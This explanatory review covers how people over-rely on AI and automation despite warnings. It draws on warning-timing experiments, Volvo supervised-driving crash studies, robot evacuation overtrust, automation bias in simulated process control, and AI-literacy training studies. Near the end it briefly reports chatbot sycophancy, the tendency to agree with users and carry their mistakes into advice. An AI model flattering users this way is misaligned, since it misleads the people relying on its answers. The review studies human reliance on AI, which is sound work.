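Being told about a rare failure is often a better way to learn about it than first-hand experience, though people tend to assume the opposite, because most people never encounter the failure themselves. A tester who has run an AI on 3,000 cases can tell a first-time user about a failure that most long-time users have never met, and no one has to be harmed to learn about it.

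Living through a failure changes behaviour, sometimes too much. Hertwig and Wulff describe the hot-stove effect, named after a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and may never go near one again, even a cold one. Similarly, someone who abandons an AI after one bad answer never sees the good answers that would have corrected the impression. The change in behaviour can also be temporary. Hertwig and Wulff cite a study of young drivers in which risky driving fell after a severe collision and stayed lower for at least two months, but rebounded significantly in the third.

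Descriptions can also make people too cautious. A parent who reads that a vaccine occasionally causes seizures may give that risk too much weight and refuse the vaccine. Hertwig and Wulff expect this to happen less when one table lists the risks of the vaccine and the risks of going without it, because the parent then exaggerates both. This suggests telling people how often they would go wrong without an AI system as well as how often the system goes wrong. A forager who hears only about the app's mistakes may fall back on their own guess, which could be worse. If a pharmacist is nearby, though, an overly cautious forager only has to make a short trip.

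### Warnings that come after a safe run

So far, we have compared people who have only a description with people who have only experience. Many AI users have both, and the order in which they get them seems to matter.

In *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, Barron, Leider and Stack (2008) had people choose between two buttons 100 times. One always paid 10 cents. The other paid 13 cents but had a one in 1,000 chance of costing the player 15 dollars. Half the participants read a warning about the possible loss before they started. The rest read it after 50 choices, with an added sentence explaining that the risk had been there from the beginning.

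The researchers then compared the last 50 choices, when everyone had read the warning. In the second version of the experiment, both buttons showed their result after every choice, so that everyone saw the same outcomes. People who got the early warning pressed the risky button 53% of the time, and people who got the late one pressed it 80% of the time. The third version postponed any loss until the end, so nobody could see one during play, and the figures were 46% and 71%. (In the first version, where people saw only the result of the button they pressed, the difference was in the same direction but not quite significant.)

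Logically, the order shouldn't matter. If the chance of a loss is one in 1,000, then 50 choices in a row will all be safe about 95% of the time (0.999⁵⁰). Someone who believes the warning should therefore expect a safe run, so having one is no reason to doubt the warning.

The late group's choices may have been reasonable, since the risky button was worth about 11.5 cents a press on average, more than the safe one. But when another 50 people read a full description of both buttons and chose for all 100 rounds in advance, only about a quarter of their choices were risky. The early warning therefore brought people closer to what they would have chosen with full information.

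It seems that people gave an early warning more weight and also tended to keep pressing the same button. Averaged over the last 50 choices, this habit accounted for only 10% to 30% of the difference between the groups. But the researchers estimate that it accounted for about 80% of the difference on the first choice after the late warning. That first choice is the one that matters for a one-shot decision, because there are no later choices in which the habit can fade.

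In a fourth version, participants spent the first 50 rounds watching outcomes from both buttons without choosing. The timing of the warning then made no significant difference, and even people who had read it at the start later chose the risky button 77% of the time. An early warning seems to work only if it arrives when people begin to make decisions. A notice that people read when they sign up for a chatbot, months before their first serious question, may come too soon.

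Barron and colleagues also describe a case from medicine. In 1995 the US drug regulator ordered its strongest type of warning for cisapride, a stomach drug. Use then fell by 17% among new patients but rose by 2% among repeat patients. This fits the experiments but is much weaker evidence, because nobody assigned patients to the two groups at random, and people who had already taken the drug without trouble may have had good reason to continue.

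Experimental results are mixed. Nigel Harvey of University College London and co-authors expected warnings to have less effect on people with more prior experience, but found that the amount of experience made no difference and that warnings could even increase risk-taking. In *Warning*, Erev, Aharonov Majar and colleagues (2026) suggest that such results occur because a warning draws attention to the behaviour it warns against. Their model predicts that a warning will backfire at first if people would otherwise hardly have considered the behaviour, and that risk-taking will then grow with experience if losses are rare. Their experiments, which included warnings about risky clicks, supported both predictions. A chatbot that warns every user not to rely on it for identifying mushrooms might therefore lead some of them to try it.

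### Stated accuracy against a personal record

Someone who has used an AI for a while may have two estimates of its error rate, the developer's and one from their own experience. Suppose the developer found 30 errors in 3,000 test cases, a rate of 1%, and the user has checked 50 similar cases and found none. Pooling the two gives 30 errors in 3,050 cases, or 0.98%, so the user's own record should barely change the estimate.

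Fifty cases without an error are consistent with a stated error rate of 1%, since 61% of users would have that record if the rate were correct. If the stated rate were 10%, only about 0.5% would. The record would then deserve more attention, and the user could reasonably suspect that the figure is out of date or that their own cases are easier than the developer's.

*Can simulated experience be harnessed to help people make investment decisions* cites a 2011 finding by Lejarraga and Gonzalez that people who have a complete description and can also sample outcomes often choose as if they had never read the description. This may help explain why the stated accuracy worked so well in Lu and Yin's second experiment, where participants had received no feedback on the model's predictions and so had no observed accuracy to compare it with.

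### Two users with the same question

Suppose two people ask a chatbot whether a mushroom is edible. One has never used the chatbot before, while the other has used it every day for a year, for recipes and emails, and has never noticed a serious mistake. Both are making a one-shot decision, but they probably need different messages about the chatbot's limits.

A first-time user reads the description before having any experience that could outweigh it. The description can be short, as long as it appears with the question and names the failure. Hertwig and Wulff cite evidence that people judge a risk to be more likely when a general warning is broken down into specific harms. By that logic, "this tool sometimes takes a death cap for an edible mushroom" should have more effect than "this tool can make mistakes". The main danger is that the user overreacts and rejects the tool where it would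 have helped, so the message should also describe what the tool does well.

The long-time user reads the same sentence after a year of good answers, so a message for this person has to address that record. It could explain that the good answers were about other subjects, and that a year without a noticeable mistake is quite likely even if the tool sometimes fails badly. But an explanation may not be enough. Barron and colleagues told their late group that the risk had been there all along, and that group still took more risks than the early group.

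The best time to warn a user may be when they first ask a new kind of question. Someone who has never acted on the chatbot's advice about mushrooms has no habit of doing so, and a warning then would come before one forms, even if they already rely on the chatbot for other subjects. None of these experiments tested whether people treat a new subject as a fresh start. The survey by Vafa and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they do, since respondents let an answer on one subject change what they expected on another.

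### Where gambles and AI differ

Researchers know the fixed odds of a laboratory gamble, but even a developer who has measured an AI's average failure rate often doesn't know the rate in a particular case. Hertwig and Wulff say that research on the description-experience gap cannot help when people have neither experience nor a valid description. People who ask an AI a one-shot question are sometimes in that position, and the AI can then honestly tell them only that nobody has measured the risk.

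The gamblers also saw every outcome they sampled, but chatbot users often can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. So the small-sample figures above are optimistic.

The stakes were small too, with a worst loss of 15 dollars in Barron and colleagues' game. The meta-analysis found no sign that paying people for their choices changed the gap, but no experiment of this kind can expose people to liver damage. People might read a warning about poisoning far more carefully than one about losing 15 dollars. But they might also be hungry or in a hurry, and have a confident-sounding answer in front of them, while people in the experiments chose between buttons on a screen with no such answer to persuade them.

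## Why do people who were told of a limit still get caught by it?

In the gambling experiments, a warning described a risk that was the same at every button press. Most limits of AI systems apply to some cases and not to others, so a person who knows about a limit still has to notice when they have reached it. Experiments with assisted driving suggest that many people fail to notice.

### Thirty minutes of good driving

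In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 106 Volvo employees drive a car that steered and kept its distance by itself. For 30 minutes, the car followed another almost perfectly around a test track near Gothenburg at up to 70 km/h. Then the lead car swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either a full garbage bag or an inflatable dummy of a stationary car. Drivers could glimpse the obstacle from a curve more than ten seconds earlier, but the lead car then hid it until about three seconds before they reached it.

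In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 people that the car could drive itself for the whole trip but asked them to supervise it anyway. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself this time, and only one driver had started to steer before it braked.

In the next two experiments, the car neither braked nor gave a warning, and the researchers did more to prepare people. Sixteen drivers read a two-page manual that described the car's limitations and their responsibility for safety. Another 60 took a half-hour class, usually between a day and two weeks before the drive. The class taught them that the car does not detect objects on the road and explained a scenario in which the driver has to brake or steer around one. Everyone saw a dashboard message if they looked away for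 too long, and half of those who took the class also saw one if they let go of the wheel.

| Instruction | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes on road | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Class | Eyes on road | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes on road | Dummy car | 3 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Dummy car | 5 of 15 |

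The reminders did keep people's eyes on the road. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) re-examined the recordings and found that all but one of the 76 drivers watched the road throughout the last two seconds. Yet 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the obstacle. The differences between the groups could have been due to chance, and holding the wheel didn't help.

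The experiments can't show how many crashes the instructions prevented, because no uninstructed group drove towards an obstacle that the car would ignore. The instructions were clearly not enough, but some of the 55 people who steered clear may have done so because of what they had read or heard. There is also little evidence on whether the class worked better than the manual. Among drivers who met the garbage bag, 27% crashed after the class and 31% after the manual, but with groups this small a real benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

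### Surprised at the same time, but slower to steer

Pipkorn and colleagues also noted when each driver first looked surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked. They compared these times with how much each driver later said they had trusted the car to handle the event. Of the 76 drivers, 46 reported high trust, 26 low trust and four something in between. All 21 drivers who crashed had reported high trust.

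High-trust and low-trust drivers looked surprised at about the same moment, typically 7.6 and 7.3 seconds before the obstacle. But the high-trust drivers typically started steering 1.1 seconds before they reached it, and the low-trust drivers 1.9 seconds before. At 70 km/h, they were 21 and 37 metres away. A third of those who crashed never touched the wheel, and about half never steered.

Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. In interviews, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although they had learned beforehand that it wouldn't. One driver was about to steer around the bag but held back, thinking the car would do so. When asked why they trusted the car, some said it had felt stable and had made no errors so far.

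Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link between trust and crashing as only an association, because drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit a garbage bag may explain it by saying they trusted the car. Inattention may also have contributed to the crashes. A separate analysis they cite found that 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the preceding half hour. But inattention doesn't explain why someone who is looking at an obstacle fails to steer.

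### Knowing a limit and recognising its case

"The car does not detect objects on the road" is a general rule, so drivers had to recognise that the thing ahead was one of those objects before they could apply it. Half an hour of driving had also taught them a competing rule, that the car slows down for whatever is in front of it. One driver who crashed reasoned that the car would brake for the obstacle because it was directly ahead and the car had been braking for the vehicle in front.

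Other drivers have overestimated a system's abilities in the same way. *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021) describes a 2012 simulator experiment by Itoh on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Some drivers expected it to brake for a vehicle that was already stationary, which it couldn't do. Itoh suggested they got this idea from repeatedly seeing it slow down behind vehicles that were stopping.

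A description of a limit therefore protects somebody only if they remember it, recognise the case and then act in time. If these steps succeed with probabilities m, r and a (each given that the one before succeeded), the chance of protection is

m × r × a.

If each of the three steps succeeds 90% of the time, all three succeed 73% of the time. That happens to be close to the share of Volvo drivers who avoided the obstacle, though nobody measured the steps separately. The formula also shows why better teaching can help only up to a point. Even if everyone remembers the limit (m = 1), at least half of the cases remain unprotected if people recognise only half of them in time.

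If recognition is the weak step, then telling people to act at the right moment should help a great deal. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) reports that nobody crashed in the same event when the car asked the driver to take over beforehand. This fits the explanation, although the comparison isn't clean, because that car took full responsibility for driving until it made the request, whereas the earlier drivers had to supervise throughout. Victor and colleagues recommend either automation that doesn't rely on the driver or a design that leaves no doubt that the driver is in charge.

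Experiencing one kind of failure doesn't necessarily help people recognise another. Halfway through the drive, the 16 people who had read the manual also experienced the car drifting into the next lane. Six let it drift, and 15 minutes later five of the 16 still hit the garbage bag. The group is too small to show whether experiencing the drift helped at all.

A forager with a mushroom app would find it harder than these drivers to recognise when a limit applies. Suppose the app warns that it sometimes mistakes a death cap for an edible mushroom. To know that the warning applies to the mushroom in their hand, the forager would have to suspect that it is a death cap, and they are using the app because they can't tell. The warning may still make them more careful in general, which is the reason the previous section gave for naming the specific harm, but it doesn't help them work out which answers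 to doubt. Similarly, "this chatbot may not know about recent changes in the law" mostly helps people who already know that the law has changed.

People can apply a limit more easily when it refers to something they can observe. Anyone can follow "do not use this app to decide whether to eat a wild mushroom", because they know whether they are planning to eat it. But this rule also excludes the many mushrooms the app identifies correctly. A narrower rule would keep the app more useful, but only people who can recognise the cases it covers could follow it.

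### Training that contradicted the car

Russell and colleagues tested how a description affects drivers when it doesn't match the car. They modified an Infiniti's steering to have two settings. On the good setting, the car stayed in the middle of the lane and managed most curves, while on the poor one it wandered from side to side and needed the driver's help in curves. Each of 96 drivers watched a training video about one setting, then drove with either that setting or the other. The video about the poor setting said drivers would probably need to intervene, and the other said they might need to in rare circumstances.

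After 45 minutes on public roads, participants drove on a test track, where they sometimes texted or watched videos. On the seventh of 12 runs, a safety driver in the back seat secretly steered the car over the right-hand lane marking for half the participants. For the others, a vehicle ahead swerved away, revealing a much slower one.

Neither the training nor the car's actual ability made a significant difference to how quickly drivers resolved the situation. Thirteen people hadn't reacted after six seconds, when the experimenter stepped in. Several of those who met the slow vehicle were watching the road but didn't brake, and said they wanted to "see what the car would do". (In that event, the cruise control was able to slow the car by itself.)

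Neither video described the failures that the drivers went on to meet, so this doesn't show that describing a limit is useless. The videos covered curves and worn lane markings, not a sudden swerve or a slow vehicle ahead. The Volvo class is a better test of a specific warning, because it did tell drivers that the car ignores objects on the road. Russell and colleagues' result suggests that lowering people's expectations in general doesn't make them much quicker to react when something unexpected happens.

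Training did affect behaviour before the surprise. Drivers told in training that the steering was good had about three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel most of the time, both on public roads and just before the surprise, whichever setting the car was on. The estimate is very uncertain, and the plausible range runs from no difference to about nine times the odds.

The surprise changed behaviour too. Afterwards people looked away from the road less, especially while they were meant to be watching a video, and their odds of having their hands off the wheel roughly halved. They did this although the researchers had told them that no further surprise was planned, and although their ratings of trust in the steering didn't fall significantly. One failure, even a harmless one, seems to have made people more careful without making them report less trust. (The next section covers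 process-control experiments that compare hearing about failures with experiencing them.)

In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, people reacted to hazards significantly later with hands-off assistance than when they drove themselves. This delay may be avoidable, since *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* cites research in which drivers who knew a system's limits and had experience with it could brake about as quickly as in manual driving.

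### Following a robot that had just got lost

Seeing a system fail might protect people when hearing about its limits doesn't. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, using a robot that guided 26 people to a meeting room. Half of them saw it navigate badly. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher controlled the robot, and on its bad runs it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one.

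While the participants sat in the meeting room, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. They opened the door and saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot, though they could have left through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

All 13 people followed a robot they had just seen fail. That is striking, but by the calculation behind the rule of three, up to about one person in five might refuse.

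The researchers also ran smaller follow-ups, which brought the total to 42 volunteers. In one, the robot stopped on the way to the meeting room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. People still followed its directions in the emergency. In another, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Some people still followed its directions, and most did not leave by the safe route they knew. Georgia Tech reports that participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself.

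The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. They also note that in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

But participants may have trusted the experimenters rather than the robot, or not believed there was a fire. Commenters on Schneier on Security's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016) raised versions of this objection. One thought that people simply do what they think others expect of them. Another argued that trust isn't all-or-nothing, using the example of an uncle who drinks and lies. You wouldn't leave your children with him or take his advice, but you wouldn't think he wanted to kill you. By the same logic, a robot that takes a wrong turn on the way to a meeting may still seem a reasonable guide out of a fire, especially if it's labelled "Emergency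 Guide Robot".

The evacuation experiment can't rule this out, and neither can the Volvo experiments. Some drivers who crashed said that it was a controlled test and that hitting the target probably wouldn't have been dangerous. The exact percentages from these experiments are therefore a poor guide to what people do when they believe their lives are at risk.

People outside laboratories also trust whoever provides a system. Two of the five drivers who crashed after reading the manual said they expected the technology to handle such a situation, and that a car that couldn't wasn't ready for use. Someone who asks a commercial chatbot about a mushroom may assume that no company would release a product that gives deadly advice. A stated limit then has to outweigh both that assumption and the user's own good experience with the system.

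### From the road to the screen

A later experiment suggests that people can over-rely on an AI without a physical machine in front of them. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people in a simulation to decide whether targets were enemy combatants or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed with each initial judgement at random. Medindia reports that participants knew the robot's knowledge was limited and its recommendations might be wrong.

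According to the Houston Herald, people gave up their own judgement in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed with them. In a second, online experiment, the figure was 67.3%. UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* reports that about 70% of participants' first choices were right but only about 50% of their final ones, and that nobody told them whether they had chosen correctly. A robot on a screen influenced people as much as one in the room.

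This result supports the broader idea that people follow an AI despite knowing it can be wrong, but the experiment differed from the evacuation one. The task was deliberately uncertain, so deferring to a second opinion was more understandable than following a robot into a dark room. The warning was also general. Participants knew the AI might be wrong but had no way to tell when, so the experiment provides little evidence about more specific descriptions of an AI's limits.

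Time pressure is the part of the driving results least likely to apply to chatbots. The Volvo drivers had about three seconds once the obstacle came fully into view, while someone reading a chatbot's answer can usually take several minutes. If the drivers' main problem was slow recognition, some of them would probably have responded correctly with more time.

The kind of error also affects whether people get a chance to reconsider. The Volvo drivers made omission errors, missing a problem because the system raised no alarm. People who followed the robot away from a safe exit made a commission error, following a wrong recommendation. Eating a mushroom because an app wrongly calls it edible is also a commission error, but the forager has to act before any harm occurs and can reconsider before then. If a chatbot wrongly says that a symptom needs no treatment, following the advice means doing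 nothing, so no later step prompts the person to reconsider.

A chatbot's wrong answer can be harder to notice than an obstacle on the road because it can look exactly like a right one. The drivers who crashed had at least seen the garbage bag, which looks different from an empty lane. A reader with plenty of time to check an answer may see no reason to do so.

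## Can training beforehand stand in for experience?

A trainer can let people see a system fail while nothing is at stake, which a written description can't do. Such practice is one kind of onboarding, which is any instruction or practice before a person first depends on a system. Practice takes more effort than a warning, so it is worth doing only if it protects people better.

### Two missed alarms in a simulated spacecraft

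*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared being told about failures with experiencing them. Engineering students in Berlin supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. It mostly ran by itself but sometimes developed a fault, such as a leaking valve. A computer aid raised an alarm, named the cause and recommended a repair. Participants could also check tank levels, flow rates and graphs themselves, and they had two small side tasks.

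Participants spent one session learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the aid, and the researchers told everyone that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid then handled all ten training faults correctly for half of the participants and missed two for the others, and the experimenter pointed out those misses in feedback.

The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid got the first nine right, then missed the tenth. Of the people who had only been told about failures, 80% didn't react before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the figures were 22.2% and 18.2%. The first group had apparently learned from one real failure what the second had learned in training, but that would be too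 late for someone who gets only one try.

But the training had a narrow effect. On the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of participants ordered the repair it recommended, with about the same rate in both groups. Earlier in the test, both groups had checked only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify each diagnosis. Most people trusted the diagnosis even after two more missed alarms during the test. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training, in which people who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later ones more carefully but didn't watch more closely for missed alarms.

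People don't dismiss a whole system when one part of it fails, which is partly good news. But it also means a trainer has to stage a failure of every function, as the researchers recommend.

The analysis covered only 23 people. The 18.2% is two people out of 11, and the 80% appears to be eight out of ten. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, but its true size could be very different from the one measured. The lack of a difference in commission errors is even weaker evidence, because a study this small could easily miss a substantial benefit.

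### Checking without noticing

In a larger experiment with the same simulation, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010, *Misuse of automation*) told 88 engineering students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check it. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Everyone then saw 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

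Nine of the 44 people who hadn't yet seen a failure followed the wrong diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). The early failure happened during the session, not in training, but a trainer could stage one. Both figures are far below the 74% in the earlier experiment, perhaps because these students had to pass a test of their fault-finding skills before they could take part. A longer run of correct diagnoses didn't significantly increase the errors.

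Five of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the readings that together showed it was wrong. Four of those five couldn't correctly report what they had seen, and three of them said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Telling people to check is therefore not always enough, because they may look at a reading without taking it in.

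*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that automation bias, which covers both omission and commission errors, "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", even in experts. The two experiments, which Manzey also worked on, seem to conflict with this, but the findings are compatible if "prevented" means "eliminated". Staged failures reduced errors without eliminating them, and instructions alone left most people unprepared for the first missed alarm.

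The review also links complacency, or insufficient monitoring, to having several tasks compete for attention. The Berlin students had side tasks, while someone reading a chatbot's answer may have nothing else to do. Training might therefore work better for chatbot users than for operators, but these experiments can't show that.

### Choosing which examples to show

The Berlin aid had two functions that could fail, so the trainer knew which failures to stage. An AI that answers questions can go wrong in many more ways, and a trainer can show only a few of them. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) proposes a method for choosing which examples to show.

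Their method assumes that people judge a new case by similar examples they remember from training. If nothing similar comes to mind, they fall back on what they believed before. Let D be the set of examples shown so far, and L(D) the total loss from the decisions such a learner would make on cases with known answers. The method starts with no examples and repeatedly adds the example z and similarity threshold γ that minimise

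L(D ∪ {(z, γ)}).

The threshold sets how similar a new case must be for the lesson to apply. In one version of the method, most of the cases a lesson covers must also call for the same decision, so that the lesson makes sense.

Suppose an AI gets 40 soccer questions and ten opera questions wrong, and people would trust it on both subjects. An example of the AI failing at soccer could prevent up to 40 errors, so it comes first. If people already distrust the AI on soccer, an opera example is more useful. The best example depends on what people believe as well as on where the AI fails.

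The researchers tested this on crowdworkers who answered questions about short passages. They could answer each question themselves or leave it to a simulated AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. In training, 50 people worked through nine examples. After each one they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and two related cases, then wrote down a lesson. They could reread their lessons during the test, which had 15 questions and no feedback.

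Only 25 of the 50 learners wrote accurate lessons. Some of the others wrote lessons that were too general, such as that the AI was good at questions about people when it was good at questions about musicians. With a rival way of choosing and presenting examples, 14 of 50 learners wrote accurate lessons.

The trained group scored 58.2 out of 100 and an untrained group 57.6, but the untrained group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Within the trained group, people who wrote accurate lessons scored 62.8 and the rest 53.5. The lessons may explain that difference, but people who write good lessons may also be better at answering questions. Even the people who wrote accurate lessons often left questions to the AI on topics where it was wrong.

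The boundary between what the AI got right and wrong in this experiment was about as simple as possible, because it followed named topics without exceptions. If half of the participants failed to learn it even with carefully chosen examples, fewer than half would probably learn a realistic one.

### Writing the rule for people

A trainer can give people the rule if they have trouble finding it. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built a program that finds groups of cases where people rely on an AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each group in plain words, comparing it with similar cases outside the group to keep the description from being too broad. Without that comparison, the model described pictures of apples as "fruit". Participants practised on an example from each group, saw whether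 they and the AI were right, and read the rule for that group.

The researchers tried this on two tasks. In one, people judged whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Person with AI, after onboarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 78.5% | 79.0% | 77.2% | 82.6% |
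| Exam questions | 52.8% | 72.9% | 75.0% | 74.4% |

Onboarding raised accuracy on the road images by 5.4 percentage points, a barely statistically significant gain, but made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations already helped people with the exam questions because they often indicated uncertainty. The AI was also much better at these questions than the participants were, and knowing that an answer was doubtful would have helped participants little if they couldn't find a better one.

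Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the exam lessons failed. They first asked whether the AI's errors formed patterns worth teaching, and used two measures to decide:

coverage = errors in the group / all the AI's errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group.

Teaching people a pattern with low coverage prevents few errors, and teaching one with a low error ratio leads them to reject many good answers. The researchers set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, so the AI gets at least one in three cases wrong within each pattern. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five such patterns, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%.

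A user who learned GPT-4o's pattern perfectly would still have no warning about almost 89% of its errors on these problems. Both models are old, and other ways of grouping the problems might reveal more patterns. But if better models make rarer and more scattered errors, there will be fewer simple rules to teach. The cut-off also excludes rare but dangerous failures, and the researchers say a lower one may be necessary when the stakes are high.

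So the patterns existed, but the program that wrote the lessons often failed to describe them accurately. Measuring only final accuracy may also have hidden some learning. In a new test, 20 people said whether they would use the AI on each of a set of exam questions, studied the lessons, and then answered again. Eighteen became better at predicting the AI's failures. But they saw the same questions both times, and there was no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

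The lessons also made people's predictions worse in some subjects. On questions about moral scenarios, the share of correct predictions fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied descriptions that didn't clearly fit. Like the Volvo drivers, they knew about a limit but had trouble recognising when it applied.

### Attaching the lesson to the case

People don't need to recognize which cases a description of the AI's behavior applies to if someone else does it for them. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) showed short descriptions alongside the cases they applied to, such as a statement that the AI was 20% accurate on that type of case. These descriptions are therefore case-specific cues, meaning signals attached to one answer that indicate how likely it is to be wrong.

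The 225 participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. In the review and bird tasks, people who had the AI and the descriptions were more accurate than people without AI, but not significantly more accurate overall than people who had the AI without descriptions. However, on one pair of woodpecker species that the AI often confused, people with descriptions did significantly better than those who saw only its answers.

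On the reviews, the descriptions didn't significantly improve accuracy on the cases they were attached to. There were only two possible answers, so where the AI was right 20% of the time, people could have been right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite answer. They either didn't realize this or didn't want to act on it.

A person who gets only one try needs a description that works immediately. In the bird task, people with descriptions did better from the start than people with only the AI's answers. In the satellite task, people with descriptions started ahead of people without any AI, but that lead disappeared. In the review task, descriptions helped only after practice. These comparisons are exploratory, so they suggest that short descriptions can work immediately but don't establish when they will.

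### Practising on a simulator

Robin Hogarth and Emre Soyer study simulated experience, in which people learn about a risk by drawing outcomes from a computer simulation instead of reading the odds. A simulator could teach people about an AI's failures in the same way. Someone thinking of using an app that identifies mushrooms could draw its past answers one by one and see which were wrong. Because each draw is quick and harmless, people could see far more cases than the 15 or 20 they typically sample in gambling experiments.

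Very rare failures would still seldom appear in training. At a failure rate of 0.1%, someone shown one answer a second for 50 minutes would see about three failures. A trainer can save time by showing more failures than would normally occur, but people may then think the system fails more often than it does.

Something like this may have happened in *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), which tested a debugging exercise on people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants judged ten reviews with an AI's help. Most then looked for mistakes in the AI's advice and explanations on eight more, with feedback after each, before judging another ten. The AI was right on 80% of the reviews in the main task but only half of those in the exercise.

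After the exercise, people's accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 28% of the time, down from 34%. They already underestimated the AI before the exercise, so a reminder of its mistakes was probably the wrong lesson for them. But the changes didn't differ significantly from those in a control group that judged the same eight reviews without feedback, so the exercise may not have caused them.

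A balanced exercise would show some failures and state how often they really occur. Research on the description-experience gap suggests that people may still give more weight to what they saw than to what they read. The trainer also has to know the true failure rate, because a simulator can only pass on what is already known about an AI.

### Teaching people about AI in general

Lessons about one system are of little use to someone who will use a different one next month. AI-literacy courses try to solve this by teaching how AI systems work, where they tend to fail and how to question their answers.

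Short texts have had mixed results. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 19 Estonian high-school students a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it. Another 17 read only a general introduction. All of them then solved eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT that was wrong half the time.

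Students who had read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. But they also rejected 37% of the correct ones, compared with 19%. Right and wrong advice were equally common, so the full-text readers made the wrong choice about whether to follow it 43% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the other group. With 36 students, these estimates are rough. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce over-reliance. One of those texts warned specifically that an AI does worse on unfamiliar data.

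Encouraging people to be suspicious can also backfire. Suspicion helps only if people can direct it at the wrong answers. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* reports that Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau found that calls for scepticism didn't improve people's performance on image-classification tasks and tended to make it worse.

Practising how to respond to a doubtful answer looks more promising. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop for French pupils, mostly aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned why chatbots make mistakes and practised judging whether a question was clear enough, whether the answer was good enough and what to ask next. Two days later, they and a group of pupils who hadn't attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. For half of the problems, the researchers suggested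 a question that left out important information.

When pupils used one of these incomplete questions, those who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. The workshop group also accepted fewer of the incomplete questions and got modestly better final scores. The workshop had used different subjects, so the pupils were applying a general habit to new material. However, the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop were absent for the test. The two groups that made up the 116 pupils in the analysis may therefore have differed in other ways.

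Teaching people to ask a chatbot better questions doesn't always improve their decisions. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people with little chatbot experience watched short videos about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user. Some of them also learned specific ways to counter it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of a question. When they then ranked items for survival scenarios with advice from GPT-4o, it was less likely to repeat their mistakes exactly. But it still carried many of those mistakes into its advice, and the final rankings didn't improve.

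Even long courses don't fully protect people from being misled by AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI-literacy programme. Those who received flawed suggestions from ChatGPT scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free ones. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

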